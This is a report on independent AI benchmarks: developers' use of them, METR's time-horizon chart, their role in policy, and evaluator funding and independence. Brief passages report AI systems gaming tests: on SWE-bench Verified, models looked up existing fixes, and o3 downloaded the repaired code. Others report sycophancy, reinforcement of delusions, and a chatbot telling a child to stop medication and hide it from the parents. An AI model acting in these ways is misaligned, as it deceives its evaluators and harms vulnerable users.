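Paech's EQ-Bench is one of the few one-person benchmarks to feature prominently in a model launch. Elon Musk's company xAI gave it its own section in *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a new model, and also reported results on Paech's creative-writing test. The company got its scores by "running the official benchmark repository" with the default settings and the judge model that Paech prescribes. It added in a note that it was "working with the author(s) to get the number on the leaderboard".

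So the public saw xAI's figure before Paech had posted one. That isn't necessarily bad, since anyone can repeat the test and xAI described its settings more fully than many developers do. But xAI had run Paech's test on its own model, unsupervised. xAI also said it had used AI models to grade Grok's style and personality during training. EQ-Bench uses an AI model as its judge too, so the high score may partly reflect training to score well with AI graders.

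By then Paech had also published Spiral-Bench, but xAI's announcement contains neither a Spiral-Bench score nor any figure for flattery. xAI had picked a small-team test that its own model led, as Google did with Vending-Bench 2 that month. When a developer quotes a small team's findings at a launch, the team gains readers, but the developer decides which findings they see.

Developers sometimes report scores achieved under easier conditions than the test's makers used. OpenAI announced that its Deep Research tool had scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. Alice Gatti, who helped write the exam, pointed out in Tech Brew's *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence* that the tool could search the internet, which her team hadn't allowed other models to do.

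#### Are the published scores true?

Developers' published scores mostly match independent results, at least on GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the average of its own runs.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
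| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Six of the seven figures from developers were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged about a point higher, which is well within the noise. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used an outside tester's figure that the company had endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

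The comparison could easily miss modestly inflated scores. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so only gaps larger than roughly 4 to 6 points counted as significant. Taking one model per developer also left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose published score was ten points above Epoch's. Developers would also be foolish to overstate their scores on GPQA Diamond, since nearly anyone can check them. If the questions had been in a model's training data, both the developer's score and Epoch's would rise, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

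Still, false scores don't seem to be the main problem. Epoch's result is consistent with that of Baack and his colleagues, because a company can mislead by choosing which scores to report, even if it reports each one truthfully. An outsider who reruns published tests will catch only false scores. To catch selective reporting, an outsider has to run the same tests on every company's models and publish all the results, as the better leaderboards do.

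### Leaderboards, headlines and bets

A rank is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show the size of the lead. xAI's announcement of Grok 4.1 listed its result on LMArena first. LMArena (also called Arena) is a site where visitors vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Grok 4.1 ranked first with a rating of 1483, and xAI claimed "a commanding margin of 31 points" over the best model from another company. On the chess rating scale, a 31-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, so voters would have preferred the rival's answer nearly half the time. xAI had also tested the model on the site under a code name before launch, a practice that has its own problems.

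News outlets reported these claims differently. Analytics India Magazine's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4.1 Is the Best AI Model on LMArena Text* put the rank in its headline and reported as fact that Grok models held the top two places on EQ-Bench. Tom's Guide's *Grok 4.1 has arrived* attributed the EQ-Bench result to xAI. Notebookcheck reported that another AI had done the judging, and added that Grok 4.1 showed slightly more signs of dishonesty and manipulation. The Decoder put a warning about sycophancy in its headline. Two of these four articles reported an unflattering finding that xAI had left out of its announcement, though four articles aren't a representative sample.

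People also bet on leaderboards. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, users can bet on which company will hold the top safety score on Spiral-Bench. Paech would largely decide the outcome by choosing which models to test and when, and he could do so unintentionally if he were too busy to test models in the final week.

Real money would make this problem more serious. A developer's staff can run a public benchmark on their own model weeks before release, as xAI did with EQ-Bench, so they would know the result before other bettors. A tester could profit by delaying a run or changing the judge. The winnings would probably be too small to influence a large AI company, which has much more to gain from customers, but they could easily exceed what a hobbyist spends on the whole project. A small team whose scores settle bets would do well to announce testing dates in advance and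 bar its members from betting.

### METR's chart

METR is too big to count as a small team, but its best-known chart shows how investors, developers and the press can treat a careful measurement once it becomes famous. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes investors and researchers studying the chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing or speeding up. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores. It also says that describing the chart as holding up the world's stock market is perhaps only a slight exaggeration. But it gives no evidence that share prices follow METR's results, and companies were spending heavily on data centres before the chart came out in March 2025.

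#### What a time horizon is

The chart plots models by release date and time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains it, begins with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.) It then runs the model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In rough form the curve is

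P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the formula gives one half. The same curve produces an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. With β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of only 2 hours.

A model's time horizon measures how much human labour it can replace, and models usually finish much faster than people do. Many readers instead assume that a model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours. One of the chart's main authors corrected this in January, in a list of limitations published by METR (2026).

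GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but an employer can't assume it will complete any given job of under two hours half the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks involve software or related technical work. When METR applied its method to computer tasks that require looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The people whose work METR times are also new to each task, so their hours are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project well.

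#### Extending the line

A more influential misreading is to extend the trend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what a skilled person can. The week the chart appeared, Benjamin Todd wrote in his newsletter that the trend, projected forward, seemed to reach AGI by 2028. He called the chart perhaps the most important piece of evidence that AGI was near. By April 2026, according to The Star, optimists were using the chart to claim that AGI was close, others saw it as evidence of an approaching apocalypse, and chief executives had changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments.

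METR's author stood by a narrower forecast that models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030 if horizons kept doubling every six to seven months, as they had over the long run. But the tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people, and it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. The author also pointed out that in one well-known forecasting model, the first automated programmer arrives anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on one parameter about which there is little data.

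Time horizons have risen faster than METR expected. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings from a 40-hour week, so at that pace the one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027. So far, people who extrapolated the trend boldly have been more accurate than those who expected it to flatten. But the ability to do a month of self-contained software work is weak evidence that a model can do everything a skilled person can.

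There is already some evidence that AI agents do worse on ordinary work than the chart suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of a few hours on real research, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates that convert general benchmark scores into METR's units. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is evidence against the conversions, not against METR's own measurements, but many forecasts rely on the conversions.

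#### How precise the chart is

Readers also tend to ignore the error bars. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate's author reported having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, even though she works at METR and thinks its tests are among the best available.

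The intervals are so wide because the tasks are nearly too easy for the models. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But none took more than 30 hours, and METR (2026) calculated in March that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. That month it also corrected a modelling mistake, and METR (2026) reported that the correction alone lowered recent results by up to 20%. From May, its website warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

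The critic Nathan Witkin, quoted in The Star, called METR's method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". METR's best reply is that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so getting one model's horizon wrong by a factor of two hardly changes the slope of the long-run trend. This is a good defence of the slope, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which of two new models is better, and the author agrees that a 10% or 20% lead means little.

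A statistical reanalysis makes even the slope of METR's chart harder to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. A burst of apparent progress could just mean that models were passing through that range. The latest models are far beyond it, so it can't explain their recent gains.

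#### The November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks, for which it estimated how long people would take, and some open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

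News coverage could have been worse, since both Faisal and Newsroom America put the weakness on judgement in their headlines. But the phrase "a week's worth of human work" leaves out that the model fails half the time and that the work is mostly software. Newsroom America also wrote that the original chart had shown a doubling every four months, which is closer to the recent pace. The original long-run trend was a doubling about every seven months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the seven-month rate and eightfold at the four-month rate.

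METR has had the same trouble with results that point the other way. In a 2025 trial, programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower, and sceptics took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has said that people over-interpret the time-horizon chart in several ways, and Derek Thompson quoted the remark in his own list of myths about the chart. METR can afford staff to publish corrections, but a hobbyist whose chart became popular would have to choose between correcting press coverage and testing the next model.

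### What buyers do with scores

People who choose models for their work seem to use public scores as a first filter. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight working on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. The academics often considered a better score enough to call a method an improvement, but the people in product and policy usually wanted more evidence before deciding.

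The interviewees gave bad scores more weight than good ones. A poor result could rule a model out, and one research engineer described a very poor one as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A good result didn't guarantee that anybody would use the model. This is mildly encouraging for small teams that look for faults, since a damaging score could cost a developer some business. But much of the testing the interviewees described was of models they were building themselves, and a software developer in the same study had never seen anyone launch or withhold a product because of a benchmark.

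Interviewees mainly complained that public tests don't resemble the work a model will do. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. Leaderboards make the second kind of comparison. Several interviewees had built their own tests, and one chief technology officer had given up on automatic tests and had people check the output by hand. This is sensible for each company, but if buyers don't share their results, the developer may never be embarrassed by a fault that ten of them found separately.

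The researchers interviewed nineteen people in September 2024, before most of today's small-team leaderboards existed, and recruited them partly through personal contacts and social media. The interviews can show how buyers reason, but the sample is too small to estimate how many reason that way.

None of these studies provides evidence about the general public. Hardy and her colleagues spoke to professionals, Baack and his colleagues read announcements, and the accounts of METR's chart concern investors, executives and researchers. They don't show whether ordinary users have ever seen a benchmark score, believe such scores, or would change chatbots because of one. GPT-5 had the top score on Spiral-Bench, but users complained that it was cold, which suggests that their own experience matters more to them than benchmark scores.

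## Have these benchmarks shaped law and policy?

Governments cite outside benchmarks as background evidence in official reports and use them in their own testing of AI models. Under EU law, a benchmark result can also help trigger legal duties, though it isn't clear that the European Commission has ever used that power. Most benchmarks that officials cite come from universities or established organisations such as METR and Epoch AI. Clear cases of a small team's score changing an official decision are hard to find, which fits the Belfer Center's finding that policymakers took up only about a fifth of adverse outside findings.

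### Background evidence

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared reference work on AI risk. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

Much of the report's evidence on what AI can do comes from outside the AI companies. Epoch AI supplied the scores for the main chart of progress in programming, mathematics and science, as well as figures on computing power, training costs and company revenue. METR supplied the finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. The report starts from software tasks that take people 30 minutes, which AI agents could finish 80% of the time, and extends the trend to tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

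Bengio and colleagues used METR's numbers more carefully than many journalists and investors have. They point out that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions, and that the test tasks leave out ordinary difficulties such as incomplete information. But a yearly report can't keep up with how fast the results change. Their evidence stops at December 2025, and they put the best 50% time horizon at just over two hours. By November 2026 it was about a working week.

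The report does use work by small teams. Its chart of hacking ability draws on four benchmarks, and two researchers, Ristea and Mavroudis, made one of them, HonestCyberEval. Mavroudis, who works at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, was also in the report's writing group, as was Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Their involvement was not improper, since the report needed people who knew the field, but hobbyists who run leaderboards are rarely invited to join such groups.

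The report's evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less independent. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, but its chart of progress on weapons-related tasks relies on figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published about their own models. Small teams would struggle to replace those figures, because publishing such tests can spread dangerous information and some of the research could break national security law.

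Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that many benchmarks are outdated or narrow, or have questions that leaked into training data, and that models often do worse in real use than in tests. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A government that relied on those benchmarks would have missed this problem, which Spiral-Bench was built to find.

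The report makes no policy recommendations, so it is very hard to trace a particular law back to a benchmark in it.

### Official testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, uses outside benchmarks in its own tests of AI models. In April 2026 it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including the ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2. CAISI (2026) describes the version it used as "a non-public dataset measuring abstract reasoning from the ARC Prize Foundation".

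The table compares DeepSeek V4 with Claude Opus 4.6, an American model that DeepSeek's own figures suggested it could match.

| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished set) | Abstract reasoning | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Software | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46 | 32 | −14 |
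| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92 | 97 | +5 |

DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind on the two tests whose questions are unpublished. This may be because DeepSeek trained its model on material close to the public tests, or because the model is weaker at puzzles and long software jobs than at exam questions. Nine tests are too few to tell which. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with models two months old.

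To combine the nine scores, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converted the abilities to a rating scale where a 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 got 999 and DeepSeek V4 got 800.

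CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine tests that covered abstract reasoning. It therefore seems to have carried about a fifth of the weight in DeepSeek's rating, which is a lot of influence for a small non-profit's test. DeepSeek could reasonably object to that weighting, but it would have a harder time claiming that CAISI picked tests to embarrass it, because CAISI committed to the list before it had the results.

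CAISI also reuses academic benchmarks. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, included CAISI scores on the hacking tests Cybench and CVE-Bench. But an agency that reuses a benchmark also takes on its flaws. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that models taking SWE-bench Verified sometimes looked up existing fixes for the bugs online. In one case, o3 downloaded the newer version of the code it was supposed to repair.

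The UK's AI Security Institute has made it easier to borrow benchmarks with Inspect, free software for running tests that comes with a collection of them. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4. A small team that writes its test for Inspect saves government testers a good deal of work, which may give the team more influence than press coverage would.

It is much less clear that CAISI's results have changed policy. In the NIST announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, which used 19 benchmarks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A low score in mathematics doesn't show that a model is dangerous, although CAISI also reported security problems, which are more relevant. If DeepSeek had scored well, Lutnick could have called it a dangerous rival and defended the same policy, so the evaluation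 probably didn't cause that policy.

### A legal trigger in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including stricter testing and oversight, on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) explains the two ways a model can get this label under Article 51. It can have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII. Those criteria include benchmarks and evaluations, as well as the model's size and number of users. The Annex doesn't specify who must build the benchmark, so in principle a one-person test could count.

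The Commission may seldom need a benchmark for this, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶. Benchmarks matter more for capable models trained with fewer calculations, which are becoming more common. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, with a plausible range of two to six. If efficiency triples each year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ calculations to train would need only about a tenth as many two years later, well below the legal threshold.

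The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) asked outside experts how to apply these rules. One study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining existing benchmarks into a measure of general capability. The study uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique that looks for the few dimensions along which models differ most. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single score can capture most of the difference between them. A regulator could then compare a model's score with those of the leading models.

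Vanschoren would add a second trigger, because a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. Models would first undergo cheap capability tests and checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those that exceeded a threshold, or were meant for sensitive uses such as medicine, would then take more expensive safety tests. He suggests that the early checks could use simulated conversations with users, as Spiral-Bench does, though he seems to have finished his research before Paech released that benchmark.

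But Vanschoren also thinks that safety benchmarks are immature and cover too little. His only example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which measures how much work a model can do, not whether it would resist human control. He recommends that regulators consider updating their benchmarks every six months, which would be hard for one person to sustain.

JRC's own researchers also have doubts. *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises their review of about 110 studies on the shortcomings of benchmarks, and raises particular concern about using them to judge high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. A wrong label would burden a harmless model, and a missing one would let a dangerous model escape scrutiny. Benchmarks seem good enough for the Commission to choose which models to examine more closely, but too weak to justify a designation by themselves. JRC (2025) expects the outside studies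 to inform work under the Act, but they don't represent the Commission's position.

### A benchmark in a legal threat

The best example of an official demand that cites a small team's work is a letter that US attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states and territories, sent to 13 AI companies in December 2025. The letter (Attorneys General, 2025) is about chatbots that flatter users and feed their delusions. Two of its footnotes cite DarkBench, a benchmark of manipulative chatbot behaviour by Esben Kran and colleagues.

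The first footnote supports a sentence that begins "Sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns". A dark pattern is a design feature that manipulates users against their own interests, and the term was already familiar from websites and games. The second footnote supports a warning that companies could be liable for using dark patterns. DarkBench therefore helped the attorneys general fit chatbot behaviour into an existing legal category. They didn't quote any of its scores or use it to compare companies.

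DarkBench strengthened a case that the attorneys general had already decided to make, and their letter would have made its case without either footnote. It opens with press reports of deaths and hospitalizations, and it quotes OpenAI's own admission that flattery can raise safety concerns, which is more awkward for the company than an outsider's score. Many of the same officials had already signed a letter to the industry in August.

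Another outside investigation, by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, had more influence on the letter's contents. The group had documented conversations between Character.AI's chatbots and accounts registered to children. The letter lists ten kinds of disturbing exchange with children and cites the group's findings for eight of them. In one, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide it from the parents. The investigation wasn't a benchmark, since it didn't give companies comparable scores, but prosecutors could quote what the chatbot had said. Small teams that want to interest prosecutors should probably publish their worst transcripts as prominently as their average scores.

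The letter comes much closer to accountability, as Bovens defines it, than a leaderboard does. The attorneys general demanded written commitments by 16 January 2026 and can sue. They also asked companies to let independent academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish the findings without needing the company's approval. It isn't clear how the companies replied.

### Which subjects reached the agenda

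Lawmakers are now addressing chatbot-fed delusions, but small teams didn't prompt them to. Newspapers were reporting cases by June 2025, two months before Spiral-Bench came out. Seven lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, and a letter from 42 attorneys general in December (Moore, 2026). By the end of July 2026, more than 30 states had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills and 16 had passed laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS report for Virginia's legislature.

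JCOTS credits journalism and academic research with revealing the harms, and lists seven news stories to show how the issue arose. A White House order also shaped the laws. It discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but exempted child safety, so several states focused on children.

JCOTS also complains of a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots, a year after Paech and Hua had each published a test of this danger. It may not have known about the tests, but a legislature also has good reason not to rely on them. After comparing 56 ChatGPT conversations, Kirgis and colleagues concluded that testing through the API isn't enough to judge a chatbot's effect on real users. A court would care about the product the victim used, so a company's lawyers could easily attack a score that came only from the API. In the chat interface, GPT-5 did reinforce delusions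 less than GPT-4o, so that part of Spiral-Bench's ranking held up.

Legislators have given less attention to other subjects that small teams measure. JCOTS found that recent chatbot laws overwhelmingly concern emotional harm, such as dependence and self-harm. A model's tendency to guess when it lacks an answer affects far more people, but it rarely leads to a death or news coverage.

No official document seems to mention Spiral-Bench by name, though one might cite academic work that its code has supported. Officials do reprint figures from METR and Epoch AI in their own charts. Both groups have measured the same things for long enough to show a trend. A group of Stanford researchers recommends that policymakers fund mental health benchmarks that involve clinical experts and designate trusted outside evaluators for chatbots. That would give tests like Spiral-Bench some of the standing that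 METR's and Epoch AI's work has, but a lone developer would probably need to recruit a clinician to qualify.

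## Who pays the testers, and how independent are they?

Measuring the same thing for years, as METR and Epoch AI have, takes steady funding, and much of the funding for AI testing comes from people and companies with a stake in AI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards from developers to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders.

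Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some get money from a developer they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an equally small field of a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies.

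The map relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it can't show secret payments. It also provides little information about one-person leaderboards, because a hobbyist's result appears in a system card only if a developer chooses to cite it.

### Where the money comes from

Hobbyists who pay for their own testing have no funder to please. But at Vals AI's rates, running a hundred agent tasks on each of ten models a year would cost $16,000 to $32,000, even without repeat runs. They are therefore likely to prefer short conversations and puzzles, and to skip the most expensive models.

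Grants pay for much bigger projects. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. Of the roughly $50.1 million with stated amounts, about $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of this is general support, which leaves Epoch free to choose its own projects. Still, few organisations would find it easy to publish something that angered a donor they relied on this heavily.

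Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest funder in AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

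Grants can also stop. Redwood Research, a non-profit that tests AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It drew on its reserves to spend $2.9 million in 2024. These figures may exaggerate the fall in funding, since American charities often have to record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. But a one-person project with no reserves could not survive even a temporary gap in funding.

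Donors influence the choice of subject too. People who fear losing control of AI have good reason to fund tests of autonomy and hacking before tests of bias or privacy. Developers aren't filling that gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 of their release reports and found that reporting on social impacts was sparse, often superficial, and declining in areas such as environmental impact.

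METR says that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave this as one reason why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". A company can stop providing free tokens at any time, and replacing them would be expensive because one attempt at a long task can cost thousands of dollars. METR could publish what the tokens would have cost to help readers judge how much it depends on them.

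Barnes's other example was money from developers' employees. METR was then open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. It has since tightened the rule. METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction.

Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, accepts donations from AI developers' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all without conditions. Transluce received nothing from the companies and has done no paid evaluations. An employee who is worried about Anthropic may well donate because Transluce is tough. But if a donor's wealth is mostly Anthropic shares, a terrible finding about Anthropic also reduces how much that donor can give.

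#### Selling to the companies on the leaderboard

Several of the best-known leaderboards belong to companies that sell AI testing. Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and earns money from subscriptions and private testing. Its customers include AI developers. Arena, the voting site, began as a research project at Berkeley and is now funded by venture capital. It launched a service that sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, then raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026. Vals AI also sells testing.

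The business model can affect the results even if none of these companies fakes a score. A tester who hopes to sell private evaluations to Google has a reason to add the tests Google cares about and to leave out a prominent table of the most harmful chatbots. Investors want growth, and a leaderboard gets most of its visitors when a famous new model goes to the top.

The best defence of these companies is that their business depends on their credibility, and one caught favouring a customer on its leaderboard would soon have few customers. That incentive does restrain them, but it has failed before. Credit rating agencies made the same argument before 2008, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and many of the top-rated securities collapsed.

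Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, disagrees with METR about taking payment from developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in larger and better-established industries. METR can afford to refuse developers' money partly because it is so good at raising donations. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A two-person team with a useful but little-known benchmark may have to either take a developer's money or give up. A rule against all such payments would therefore favour organisations that rich donors already like.

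### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, is the clearest example of how a developer's money can affect a benchmark. It contains very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2%.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25%. Epoch updated its paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying.

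Epoch's associate director at the time, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing another 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the answers.

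In April 2025 Epoch itself ran the public version of o3 and got about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, and on a different selection of problems. But readers had to weigh these explanations knowing that OpenAI owned most of the test and that Epoch had kept quiet about it.

The secrecy and the ownership seem worse than the payment. OpenAI could study questions that its competitors couldn't see, and for some weeks it could stop Epoch from disclosing a fact that readers would have wanted to know. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred. Here OpenAI paid for the development, and then OpenAI and Epoch both conducted the test.

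Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. When choosing partners, it also considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It still works with OpenAI, which it lists for 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a checking tool for a newer set of unsolved problems. It also lists Google DeepMind, whose "AI co-mathematician" it evaluated on FrontierMath, so DeepMind's product was tested on problems that belong largely to its rival OpenAI. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks within a diversified portfolio, whereas Transluce doesn't hold shares in AI developers.

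### Friends, spouses and future employers

In September 2026, the White House and AI companies were discussing who should evaluate AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups' personal ties to the top AI companies were too close. Critics also objected to the groups' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes.

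Much of the criticism concerned METR, which had helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where people share models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and repeated that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small, and that people who had worked at the companies were well suited to evaluating models.

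METR's answer about Christiano addresses the dates but not the concern that the prospect of a board seat could have influenced the investigation. People usually know about a possible seat before they take it, though there is no public evidence that this one affected the investigation.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but argued that under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have dated or lived with, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

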